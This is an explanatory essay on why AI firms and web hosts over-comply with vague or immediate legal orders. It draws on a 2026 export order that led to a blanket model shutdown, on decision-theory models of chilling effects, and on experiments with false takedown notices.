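# Over-compliance with vague and immediate AI orders: why firms withdraw whole capabilities, and who is harmed

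## What over-compliance means and how an AI firm can carry out an order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

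Over-compliance means removing or restricting more than a law or order requires. The term is common in writing on economic sanctions, where a bank may turn away lawful customers for fear of serving a forbidden one. Alena Douhan, a UN Special Rapporteur who studies how sanctions affect human rights, defined it in a 2022 report as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions" (quoted in *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights*, Opinio Juris, 2025). She also included motives in her definition, namely fear of an accidental violation, worry about reputation and the wish to limit compliance costs. A definition for AI should leave motives out because they are in dispute. A firm may cut off lawful users because it fears a penalty or because it cannot tell them apart from everyone else.

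Over-compliance also comes in degrees. The extreme is blanket withdrawal, in which the firm switches off a whole model, feature or service for everyone, although the order concerned only some users or uses. Targeted compliance restricts only the users, uses or outputs that the order covers. The U.S. Treasury (2023) draws a similar line in banking, using "de-risking" for banks that cut off broad categories of customers indiscriminately instead of analysing and managing the risk those customers pose. Congress had defined the term more widely, so that dropping a single customer could count, but according to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*, Treasury said its main concern was the wholesale decisions. An AI firm can also over-comply on a smaller scale, by running a filter that blocks some harmless requests (false positives) along with the forbidden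 ones.

### Vague, immediate and broad orders

A mandate is a binding law, rule or order that requires a firm to stop or restrict something. It can be hard to obey narrowly for quite different reasons, which people often confuse.

- **Vagueness:** the firm cannot tell what the authority forbids, or what would satisfy it. Example: a rule against "dangerous" security advice that gives no definition of dangerous.
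- **Immediacy:** the firm has no time to check or build anything. Example: an order that arrives on a Friday evening and binds from that minute.
- **Breadth:** the order plainly covers a great deal. Example: a ban on use by anyone in the world who is not a US citizen or lawful resident.

If an authority orders a firm to close a model to everybody and the firm does so, it has complied, so a shutdown's breadth alone does not show over-compliance. A firm given a vague order with a long deadline has time to ask questions, hire lawyers and wait for guidance. An immediate order can do damage even when it is clear, because the firm can use only the controls it already has.

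The June order mixed all of these. Its coverage was very broad but fairly clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition Commerce relied on counts as a foreign national any person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and any entity not incorporated in the United States. The reason for the order was vague, because Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Anthropic had to guess at that reason, but it had little need to guess whether the order covered Americans.

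### Notice and takedown

Much of the research on over-compliance concerns websites, particularly notice and takedown, a system in which a host keeps its legal protection by removing material after a complaint. In the United States, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 sets out this system for copyright. Its "safe harbour" protects hosts from paying damages for what their users upload.

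The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out how a copyright takedown works. Only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send the host a notice, which must identify the work and the infringing copy, give enough information to find that copy, and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The penalty of perjury applies to the sender's claim to act for the owner, but anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can owe damages. No court reviews the notice first. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" and promptly tell the user who posted it. The law sets no deadline in hours or days. The Copyright Office says only that the time depends on the host's type and size, and that larger hosts should generally move faster.

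A host can legally ignore a notice, but it risks losing the safe harbour. Without that protection, the copyright owner can sue the host for damages over its user's upload. The owner still has to win the case, since losing the safe harbour does not by itself make the host liable. A host that removes the material in good faith is not liable for the removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful, provided it notifies the user and follows the rules on counter-notices.

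A user can reply to a removal with a counter-notice. In it, the user states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through mistake or misidentification, gives a name, address and telephone number, and accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host passes this to the complainant and must restore the material between ten and fourteen business days later, unless the complainant files a lawsuit first. So a mistaken removal lasts about two weeks even when the user objects on the first day. If the host removes material without a notice because the infringement looked obvious, the safe harbour does not require it to tell the user.

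The EU's Digital Services Act allows many more complainants. It requires hosts to let any individual or entity report content they consider illegal, whether or not they own anything in it (Better Regulation, *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*).

A takedown notice identifies a particular item at a particular address, so the host can comply narrowly by deleting that item, which burdens it very little. An order to exclude a class of people or purposes from using an AI model leaves the firm to find the members of that class itself. Research on takedowns is therefore good evidence of how readily firms remove things when in doubt, but weaker evidence of what they do when they have no means of telling which users or purposes the order covers.

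### Ways to restrict a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that users send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the provider's servers. The provider can therefore step in at several points. The preparation times here are rough estimates based on how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own systems.

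| Means | What the firm needs | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A list of the accounts to block or admit | Hours, with the list in hand |
| Location | Country of connection or billing | Hours, if a regional block already exists |
| Verified identity | Official documents from each user | Weeks or longer for a large user base |
| Type of request | Written rules, training examples, a tested threshold | Weeks to adjust a classifier, months to build one |
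| Older model | A trigger for diverting requests, and an older model with spare capacity | Hours, if both are already running |
| Switching off | No information about users | Minutes to hours |

Restriction by account works best when the firm admits a short list of known customers. At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved partners, mainly organisations that defend computer systems (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI approves particular customers for its less restricted cybersecurity settings, and they must also enable the setting for each request that uses it. But an account does not reliably identify the person typing. Businesses build their own apps on top of a model, and the provider can then identify the business but not its users. i-SCOOP's *Fable 5 blocked outside the US after government export order* raised this problem about the June shutdown.

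An AI firm can easily check a user's location, but the result can be wrong. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the places where customers may use its API and warns that use from anywhere else may lead to a blocked or suspended account. But a connection shows where a user is, or appears to be, and not their nationality. A block on connections from outside the United States would therefore cut off an American in Paris but not a French engineer in Chicago. Companies are also hard to place. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from excluded regions, including China, kept gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic responded by also barring any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. To enforce that rule, it needs ownership records, which a sign-up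 form does not supply.

Identity verification comes closest to what a nationality rule requires. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for "a few use cases" in which users present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside vendor collects and holds both. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar check on individuals, and a review of businesses that can draw on registration and tax records and can end in refusal. Neither company designed its check to establish nationality. Both accept driver's licences, which American states issue to foreign residents as well as citizens. A firm that had to exclude foreign nationals would instead need passports or residence papers from every user it wanted to keep. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model covered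 by the June directive as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The firm can also filter requests by their content, regardless of who sends them. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens a model's requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work goes into a good one. The Anthropic team wrote rules about what to block, trained the classifiers on synthetic examples, and chose the score above which the system refuses. They then ran the finished system on live traffic to see how much it would flag, and had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

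Those numbers come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject most users never raise. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify, because someone repairing a program and someone attacking it may both start by asking where its flaws are. Fable 5's launch classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

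The best public evidence on how fast a firm can adjust a classifier also comes from June. Between the order on the 12th and its announcement on the 30th, Anthropic trained a new version that blocked a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, in over 99% of cases. The new version also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already had a working classifier, a known target and strong reasons to hurry, so less than three weeks is probably close to the fastest a firm can manage. No classifier of this kind can enforce a rule about nationality, since a German and an American can send the same request.

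Falling back to an older model reduces what users lose. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, where the older GPT-5.2 handles the risky traffic. OpenAI at first ran its checks on whole accounts, so one suspicious pattern could affect a developer's other work. Developers could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to check each request instead in most cases.

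A firm can switch the model off without knowing anything about its users, and doing so ends access through the provider for everyone the order covers. For an order based on nationality that takes effect the same evening, this may be the only step on the list that the firm can be sure is enough. The firm can then readmit customers as it verifies them, so how long a blanket withdrawal lasts is as informative as whether it happened.

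None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy that sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer cannot block accounts or screen requests. It can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies people already hold. An order to withdraw such a model can still slow its spread and stop the next release.

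### The prediction

Evidence from platforms suggests that AI firms will restrict far more than a mandate requires, and will often withdraw the whole model, when the mandate is unclear, takes effect immediately and punishes only under-compliance. If this prediction is right, firms should over-restrict less when the authority says precisely what it wants, allows time to build a narrower control, or protects firms that comply narrowly in good faith.

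Evidence that website hosts examine doubtful takedown notices carefully and reject most of the bad ones would count against this explanation. So would evidence that AI firms under sudden orders sort their users with the tools they have, or keep the service running while they challenge the order in court. If firms withdrew just as much under clear rules with a year's notice, the cost of compliance or a wish to put pressure on the government would be a more likely cause than vagueness and haste.

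Incapacity is harder to rule out as an explanation. A firm that cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones will switch the model off whether the penalty for under-compliance is ruinous or just large enough to make it obey, so a single shutdown is not enough to tell whether fear of penalties or incapacity was the cause. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for a firm that already has a workable way to sort its users. Such a firm will still cut off people the order did not cover if fear of penalties drives over-compliance, but not if the only problem was a missing tool.

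## Why a firm would withdraw more than the law asks

A host that is unsure whether a user's post is lawful risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful post, while taking down a lawful one usually costs it very little. A host that cares only about money will therefore remove a post if it sees even a modest chance that the post is unlawful. Legal scholars and economists worked out most of this reasoning decades ago, in writing about libel, pollution and accidents. Much of it applies to AI firms, but some of the conclusions change because an AI model is worth far more to its owner than a single post is to a host.

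### Chilling effects

American lawyers speak of a chilling effect when fear of punishment keeps people from doing something lawful. A well-known statement of the idea comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a broad Alabama libel rule. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true criticism, if they doubted that they could prove it in court or feared the expense of trying (quoted in Penney 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*).

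Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, developed this into a general theory, which he called a "branch of decision theory". A rational speaker who knows that her words are lawful must still consider that a court may decide otherwise. Schauer described the result as "a fear that lawful conduct may nonetheless be punished" (quoted in Penney). Laws are partly meant to deter unlawful acts, so he counted only the loss of lawful acts as harm.

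Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's list of what a speaker may fear, from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about violent threats. He may fear that he will misjudge whether his own statement is a threat, that the legal system will misjudge it, or that he will face legal costs whatever the outcome. A clearer rule should reduce both kinds of misjudgement, but it does much less about legal costs, because a speaker may have to pay lawyers even when he wins.

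Penney thinks the whole account rests on weak evidence. Many psychology experiments suggest that people do not weigh costs and benefits the way Schauer assumed. People often do not know the law well enough for it to affect them, and Penney finds little evidence that legal penalties deter. These objections damage a theory of individual speakers more than a theory of firms, because a large company has lawyers who read the orders it receives, and it routinely prices risks. Penney's own theory, which gives more weight to social pressure, also predicts that more personal threats have a stronger chilling effect. That prediction fits emergency orders well, since an order that names one company is about as personal as regulation gets.

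### Uncertainty can also cause too little compliance

Vague law can make firms too careful or not careful enough. Calfee and Craswell worked out when each happens in a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). They also published a journal article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

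In their model, a firm chooses a level x of some risky activity. For an AI firm, x could be how permissive a filter is. The activity brings the firm a benefit B(x) and causes other people harm L(x). The firm does not know exactly where a court will set the limit, only the probability F(x) that the limit will be below x, in which case the firm must pay for all the harm. The firm therefore maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x).

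Let x* be the level that is best for society, where a little more activity would add exactly as much harm as benefit. If the firm starts at x* and goes slightly further, its expected profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability of liability rise with x. The firm under-complies if the result is positive and over-complies if it is negative. The part before the minus sign is the attraction of getting away with it, since there is some chance that the firm will never pay for the extra harm. The part after it is the danger of crossing the line. Each step raises the probability that the firm will have to pay for everything, including harm it would have caused anyway.

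As an invented example, suppose a firm has set its filter at the best level for society. The remaining harm is $1 million, and there is a 40% chance that a court will make the firm pay for it, so the firm's expected bill is $400,000. Loosening the filter slightly would earn the firm $50,000 and add $50,000 of harm. If loosening also raised the chance of liability to 45%, the expected bill would rise by $72,500, so the firm would lose by loosening and gain by tightening. If the chance rose only to 42%, the bill would rise by $41,000, and the firm would gain by loosening.

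A firm's caution depends on how much its own care reduces the chance of punishment. If inspectors catch offenders more or less at random, extra care gives little protection and firms do too little. Firms tend to do too much when the authority is watching closely and will judge how much the firm did to comply, because extra care then makes punishment much less likely.

Calfee and Craswell also found that firms can be likely to over-comply when courts are equally prone to err in either direction. A firm that is slightly too lax may have to pay full damages, while one that is slightly too strict loses only a little business. Risk aversion strengthens the effect. But the effect depends on a sudden jump in the penalty at the legal limit. Over-compliance disappears from their model if the firm pays only for the harm above that limit, because a slight breach then brings only a slight penalty.

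Later writers have not settled which effect is usually stronger. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, say that a rational party may respond to more uncertainty by slightly raising or lowering its effort. They think uncertainty is costly in itself, and point out that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions, which implies that vagueness usually weakens compliance. Vagueness alone is therefore not enough to predict that AI firms will over-comply with an order; the prediction also depends on the penalty, the chance of detection and what the firm stands to lose.

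### Why hosts remove more than authors would

For website hosts, these conditions mostly point towards over-compliance. Collateral censorship occurs when an intermediary, such as a host, suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability for what others say. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, takes the term from the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who used it in a 1999 article on free speech and hostile environments. Wu's main point is that liability for speech always suppresses some speech, even when the liability falls on authors, but hosts will suppress more than authors themselves would.

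Hosts remove more than the law requires partly because they gain less from a post than its author does. People post to build a reputation, warn others, take revenge on a bad seller or express themselves, and the host gets none of these benefits. It may earn advertising revenue, but that depends on having many posts and hardly at all on any particular one. A host therefore loses "little or nothing" by deleting a post, while the author loses everything the post was for. The host also runs a greater risk. An author usually knows the facts behind a claim and has time to collect evidence, whereas a host has to judge a great many posts quickly, about matters it knows nothing about. An accurate report of wrongdoing at a company may be extremely valuable to the public, but it is also one of the riskiest things a host can carry.

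In principle, a user could pay the host to take the risk. Wu explains that this rarely happens because negotiating over each post costs too much, and a user with no money can't credibly promise to cover the host's losses.

Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, adds that intermediaries often have only crude tools, and that dropping a marginal website is nearly always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. If an official asks a host to keep a site out of Utah, the host will find it easier to take the whole site down than to work out where each visitor is. In one case, the voting-machine maker Diebold demanded the removal of a link on the site of IndyMedia, a news network. A company that supplied the site's internet connection had no access to the page, so it could comply only by cutting off IndyMedia entirely.

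Kreimer describes a case in Pennsylvania, where officials asked internet service providers to block about 400 addresses that they said carried child pornography. The providers' methods also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. In all but one instance, the providers acted without waiting for a court ruling. When one provider insisted on a court order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of helping paedophiles. So a firm may fear public disgrace as well as a fine, and officials can impose disgrace without going to court.

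### A decision rule

These arguments fit into a simple rule for whether to keep an item, which could be a post, a user's account or a kind of request to an AI model. Suppose the firm gains b from keeping the item, and the item is unlawful with probability p. If the firm keeps an unlawful item, it faces a penalty D with probability q. If it removes a lawful one, it pays w on top of the lost gain, for instance as compensation to the user.

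Keeping the item is worth b − pqD on average. Removing it is worth −(1 − p)w. The firm therefore keeps the item if

b + (1 − p)w ≥ pqD

Solving for p gives the highest probability of unlawfulness that the firm will tolerate:

p* = (b + w) / (qD + w)

Suppose a host earns $1 from an item and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 penalty if the item is unlawful. If wrongful removals cost the host nothing, p* is 1/100, so it removes anything more than 1% likely to be unlawful. It therefore removes every item that is 2% likely to be unlawful, even though 49 out of 50 such items are lawful. If each wrongful removal costs the host $50, p* rises to 51/150, or 34%, and the host keeps those items up.

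US copyright law deliberately keeps w close to zero by shielding hosts that remove material in good faith. If the rule is right, lawmakers should be able to reduce over-removal by raising w or lowering p.

Vagueness affects p. Under a clear rule, the firm can see that most items are almost certainly lawful or almost certainly unlawful, so even a 1% cut-off removes few lawful ones. Under a vague rule, many lawful items become doubtful, and all of those fail the test. Harsh penalties and vague wording therefore do much more damage together than either does alone.

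The rule so far assumes that no authority ever punishes a lawful item, but Schauer worried that courts make mistakes. If wrongful removals carry no penalty, the firm will remove an item it knows to be lawful whenever the chance of mistaken punishment exceeds b/D, which is one in a thousand in this example. Legal costs have the same effect. If one item in a hundred leads to a dispute that takes $500 of a lawyer's time, the average cost is $5 per item, five times what the host earns from it.

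This analysis assumes that the firm knows the odds and cares only about money. But its staff may also feel a professional commitment to their users, or may misjudge the odds. A frightened executive who greatly overestimates q will remove far more than the rule predicts. An executive who has never heard of the law will remove nothing. Laboratory experiments can test whether people who face such incentives behave as the rule predicts.

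### What a deadline adds

Applying the rule item by item takes time. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 requests, 3% of them unlawful, and the figures are otherwise the same as before, with no cost for wrongful removals. If the firm can review the requests, it removes the 300 unlawful ones and serves the other 9,700.

A firm without time to review requests must treat them all alike. Serving them would earn it $10,000 but bring expected penalties of $30,000 (300 × 0.1 × $1,000), so it refuses all 10,000, including 9,700 lawful ones. A firm with time for review faces the same law and penalty, so the lack of review accounts for the whole difference in what the two firms refuse.

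A longer deadline helps only if the firm wants to use the extra time. Accurate review would let this firm earn $9,700 instead of nothing, so it will pay at most 97 cents to review each request. That is far too little to pay a lawyer but may be enough for an automated filter. A longer deadline should therefore help most where the firm can build a cheap way to sort requests.

Making wrongful removals expensive does not solve the problem for a firm that cannot tell lawful requests from unlawful ones. Once each wrongful removal costs more than about $2.06, the firm switches from removing everything to serving everything, including all 300 unlawful requests. At that point it would pay up to $2.97 to review each request, but review may not be available if the order takes effect tonight.

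An order may also attach the full penalty to any breach, however small. Suppose a filter misses only one forbidden request in 100,000, and an AI model receives a million forbidden requests. The firm should expect about ten breaches, and its chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Even with this excellent filter, the firm is almost as likely to face the full penalty as it would be with no filter, and it can rule the penalty out only by switching the model off. The firm wouldn't have this reason to switch the model off if the authority accepted a filter of that quality as compliance.

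### Four causes of a blanket withdrawal

A shutdown that looks like fearful over-compliance may have another cause. The easiest way to tell the possible causes apart is to ask what would lead the firm to restore the service.

| Cause | The firm's position | What would bring the service back |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of error | It can separate covered from uncovered users fairly well, but expects punishment for any mistake | A credible promise not to punish honest mistakes, even with no new tools |
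| Inability to separate in time | It has no working way to tell covered from uncovered users when the order takes effect | A finished tool, with customers returning in batches as the firm clears them |
| Breadth of the order | The order covers every user | A change in the order |
| Bargaining or protest | It could comply narrowly, but hopes that a shutdown will win concessions or public support | A concession, or signs that the tactic has failed |

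The wording of the order shows whether its breadth caused the full withdrawal. If the order covers only some users, the best evidence would come from comparing several firms that received it but differ in how well they can identify those users. If even firms that can identify them well withdraw the capability from everyone, fear or protest becomes more plausible than inability to separate users.

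Fear and protest are harder to tell apart. In either case the firm has reason to publicise its shutdown, because angry customers want to know what happened and the firm would like them to blame someone else. A better test than publicity is how the firm responds when the authority offers it a safe and narrow way to comply. A frightened firm should accept quickly, while a firm using the shutdown as leverage will want something more. Closing products that the order did not cover, or closing early instead of using the time to prepare, would also suggest protest. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be better evidence than any of this.

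In the decision rule, protest is an extra gain from withdrawal. It has to outweigh the revenue the firm gives up, so protest costs the firm less when it withdraws a minor feature or acts in a small market than when it withdraws its main product.

Fear and inability also overlap, because whether a tool is good enough depends partly on the penalty for its mistakes. Suppose a firm has a nationality check that is right 98% of the time. The firm can use it if the authority tolerates a 2% error rate, but not if the authority treats each error as a violation. Saying that the firm is unable to comply narrowly therefore assumes something about what it fears.

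### How far posts resemble AI capabilities

The comparison with takedowns is weakest on the size of b, the amount the firm earns from the item. When wrongful removal costs nothing, the rule says that a firm withdraws an item if the penalty exceeds b/(pq). For a post that earns $1, with a 1% chance of being unlawful and a 10% chance of punishment if it is, any penalty above $1,000 is enough. For an AI firm's main model, which might earn $100 million over the period of a shutdown, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion at the same odds. The slight legal doubt that leads a host to delete a post would therefore not be enough to make an AI firm withdraw its main model.

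An authority that gives a firm a direct order knows which firm to check and will probably do so. If the order bars some group of users and the firm goes on serving everyone, it is practically certain to be serving some of that group. Both p and q are then close to 1, so the firm is better off withdrawing the model if the penalty exceeds the $100 million. When a firm does switch off a flagship model, the rule therefore suggests that it saw a violation as nearly certain and had no narrower way to avoid one. It also suggests that the firm will work hard to restore the model, since every day offline is expensive, whereas a host that has deleted a post has no such reason to look at it again.

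Wu argues that collateral censorship does not arise when a firm is really speaking for itself, or when lawmakers designed the liability for the intermediary. An AI firm's model composes its own answers, and an order to suspend the model is aimed at the firm's own conduct, so a model shutdown is not, strictly speaking, collateral censorship. It can still produce the same imbalance, because the firm bears the whole penalty while its users receive much of the benefit of keeping the service open.

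The comparison with posts works much better for single topics and features inside an AI product. Most subscribers will not cancel because a model refuses one question in a thousand, just as advertisers do not leave a website over one deleted post. How a firm charges may matter too. Wu notes that auction sites lose significant money whenever they block a listing, which makes them less like an ordinary host. An AI firm that charges for each request also loses money when it refuses one, so it would probably be slower to refuse than a firm that charges a flat monthly fee.

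Whether customers notice over-compliance also matters. Kreimer thought that an internet provider that blocked all pornography might lose many customers, while one that secretly blocked a third of it might not. By the same reasoning, AI firms are likely to over-comply more through filters that refuse a little too often than through shutdowns that every customer notices. Excess refusals are also much harder for outsiders to measure.

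The rule therefore predicts the most over-compliance for capabilities that are worth little to the firm and a great deal to other people. Possible examples are security analysis for volunteers who maintain free software, and access in a country with few paying customers. The formula includes the value to users only to the extent that they pay for it or can harm the firm for refusing. In the example of the 10,000 requests, suppose that each lawful request was worth $20 to the person who made it. Blanket removal saves the firm $20,000 (the expected penalties minus the lost revenue) and costs its users $194,000.

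That may still be the right outcome for society. Blocking everything also stops 300 unlawful requests, and if each would have done more than about $650 of harm, the benefit outweighs the users' loss. Many requests for spam or petty fraud would do less harm than that, but serious help with a biological weapon would do far more. The firm bases its decision on the penalty rather than this comparison, and the penalty may bear little relation to the harm.

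### When firms under-comply or go to court

The decision rule also covers firms that keep items they know are unlawful. When b is at least as large as qD, the cut-off p* reaches 100%, so the firm keeps everything, and raising the cost of wrongful removals makes no difference. For the host with a $1 gain and a $1,000 penalty, this happens when the chance of punishment is one in a thousand or less. For the AI firm with $100 million at stake, it happens even when punishment is certain, if the maximum penalty is a $20 million fine.

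Firms should under-comply most often when the product is very profitable, the penalty is capped and violations are hard to detect. A vague order can help such a firm, which can interpret it in its own favor and argue later that it acted in good faith. Threats to prosecute executives or cancel government contracts make under-compliance less likely, because they may matter more to the firm than any fine.

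A firm can also challenge the order in court, either after complying or while it keeps the service running. Kreimer expected intermediaries to do this rarely, because a host that wins protects only its own small profit from the speech in question and so usually prefers to give up the customer. An AI firm can have much more money at stake. If a model earns $5 million a day and a lawsuit has a 20% chance of restoring it 60 days sooner, the suit is worth $60 million on average before legal fees, enough to pay for a large legal team.

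Suing is most attractive when a judge can suspend the order quickly and penalties do not build up in the meantime. Without those protections, a firm that keeps operating while it sues risks the full penalty if it loses, so it is more likely to comply first and sue afterwards. A firm that needs the same government's goodwill for its next licence or contract may not sue at all, even with a strong case. It also has some reason to wait for a competitor to sue, since a ruling that narrows the authority's powers would protect every firm in the industry, while the firm that sued would pay the legal costs.

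Lawful users who lose access could try to sue instead, but they may not succeed. Penney notes that in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people could not challenge government surveillance on the ground that it had chilled them, partly because it regarded their losses as "self-inflicted injuries". If an order never covered the users who lost access, the government could similarly argue that the firm cut them off.

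## Experiments with false takedown notices and laboratory players

Since at least 2003, researchers have tested whether hosts check complaints by posting something lawful, sending the host a false complaint about it and seeing what happens. Because they chose the texts themselves, they could usually be sure that a removal was over-removal and that their complaint had caused it. But the three tests with the fullest results covered only 19 hosts in total. They concerned web pages, comments, links or product listings, and none involved an AI model.

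### Old books and a free email address

In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, researchers at Oxford, posted text from the chapter on freedom of speech in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a major American provider and the other by a major British one. The copyright had expired long before. The researchers then complained to both providers in the name of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions (Ahlert 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*).

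The American provider never refused, however. In *more on copyright takedown experiment* (2004), an email to a mailing list, Ahlert explained that the team stopped after two exchanges because the next step was to lie under penalty of perjury. He thought the provider was following a standard procedure and had not looked at the page. The perjury rule therefore protected the text by deterring the complainants, not by making the host check the complaint, and a complainant beyond the reach of American courts might have signed anyway.

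*Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of the study, reports that the researchers blamed the British provider's haste on the lack of a standard European procedure. They may be right, but the study tested only one provider in each country, so the difference could just as easily come from the two companies' habits.

A larger test followed in 2004. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes how the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, a famous Dutch author, with ten Dutch providers. The first line gave the date, and a line at the end said the work was in the public domain. Posing as an invented "E.D. Dekkers society", the group then wrote to each provider from a Hotmail address, claimed the copyright and warned that the provider would be liable if it did not act immediately.

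Seven of the ten removed the text. Yourhosting was the fastest, taking under three hours. It told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Tiscali, one of Europe's largest internet providers, took a day. Wanadoo gave its customer 24 hours to remove the text, forgot about it, and took the page down only after a second complaint ten days later. iFast took about three days and, without being asked, also sent the complainant its customer's address, date of birth and telephone number.

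Nas decided in advance that the customer would never answer a provider's questions, because she wanted to see what providers did when they had to decide alone. This probably raised the number of removals. LaDot, for example, told the complainant that it could not judge copyright disputes, and that he should go to the police or a court if the customer claimed to have permission. The customer did not reply, and LaDot removed the page three days later. It might well have left the page up if the customer had replied.

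The sample is also very small. Even if Nas had picked the ten providers at random, seven removals out of ten would be compatible with a true removal rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test is good evidence that false complaints often worked on Dutch providers in 2004, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Vagueness doesn't explain these removals very well. European law was vague about how a provider should handle a complaint, but the complaint itself was specific, and anyone who read the first line of the page had good reason to doubt it. Nas found evidence that only one of the ten providers had looked at the page. Most seem to have decided that reading a customer's home page wasn't worth a minute of their time. The decision rule described earlier predicts this when an item earns the host almost nothing and the host loses nothing by wrongly removing it.

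### Undefined terms and a 36-hour deadline

Indian rules issued in April 2011 come closer to the kind of mandate thought to cause over-compliance. They barred content that was "disparaging" or "grossly harmful", or that could "harm minors in any way", and defined none of these terms. A company had 36 hours to act on a complaint. It did not have to tell the user, and the user had no right to a counter-notice.

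For *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011), Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven prominent companies, whose names he withheld. Some of the times in this table are upper limits, because Dara often recorded when he noticed a removal rather than when it happened.

| Company | Subject of the complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, search engine | Links to three websites about gambling | Said that the rules did not apply to it, but removed every page of all three sites; replied after 120 hours |
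| B, news site | One reader's comment on the campaign for a new state, Telangana | Removed all 15 comments under the article within about 72 hours |
| C, news site | One comment on legalising gambling, as well as an article, an advertisement and some search results | Removed the comment and seven others within about 48 hours, but kept the article |
| D, web portal | Links to the same three gambling websites | Rejected the complaint, but the links disappeared anyway |
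| E, search engine | Links to the same three gambling websites | Denied responsibility, then removed the links after seven days |
| F, shopping site | A brand of nappies, on the ground that nappies can cause rashes | Refused within 36 hours |
| G, news site | Two comments on the Telangana protests | Removed both comments, and nothing else, within 12 days |

Dara concluded that six of the seven companies over-complied, but that count is probably a little high. As he acknowledged, D may have bought its search results from E, in which case the links disappeared from D's site when E removed them, whatever D had decided. Two of the three gambling websites did offer gambling, so the complaint about them may have been partly justified. But those two sites had separate sections for games of skill, such as chess, with no prize money, and the third site only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.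 Company A removed every page it had indexed on the three sites, more than 2,000 on each. The complaint had told A to keep out "similar" links, which may partly explain why it removed so much.

B and C removed material that nobody had complained about. One of the 14 extra comments B deleted only asked whether the people involved in violence at a university were students or thugs. B's response was the closest in these tests to a blanket withdrawal, because it deleted an entire discussion instead of judging one comment.

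Company C protected its own work more than its readers'. Dara complained about one of its news articles on gambling and about a reader's comment on the same subject. C replied that the article expressed views on a public issue and was not illegal, but it deleted eight consecutive comments, most of which only argued for or against legalising gambling. The comparison is imperfect, because Dara accused the article of being disparaging and the comment of relating to gambling, and the takedown rules did not cover a company's own articles. Still, this is what one would expect if firms spend their legal effort on the content that matters most to them.

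The deadline probably mattered less than it seems. Company A took 120 hours to reply and Company E took a week to act, so both removed the links after the deadline had passed. They had time to examine the complaints properly but either did not do so or did not trust their own conclusions. Dara blamed the undefined terms, the short deadline and a shortage of legal resources. He varied the complaints to learn which of these mattered, but seven companies are too few to separate their effects.

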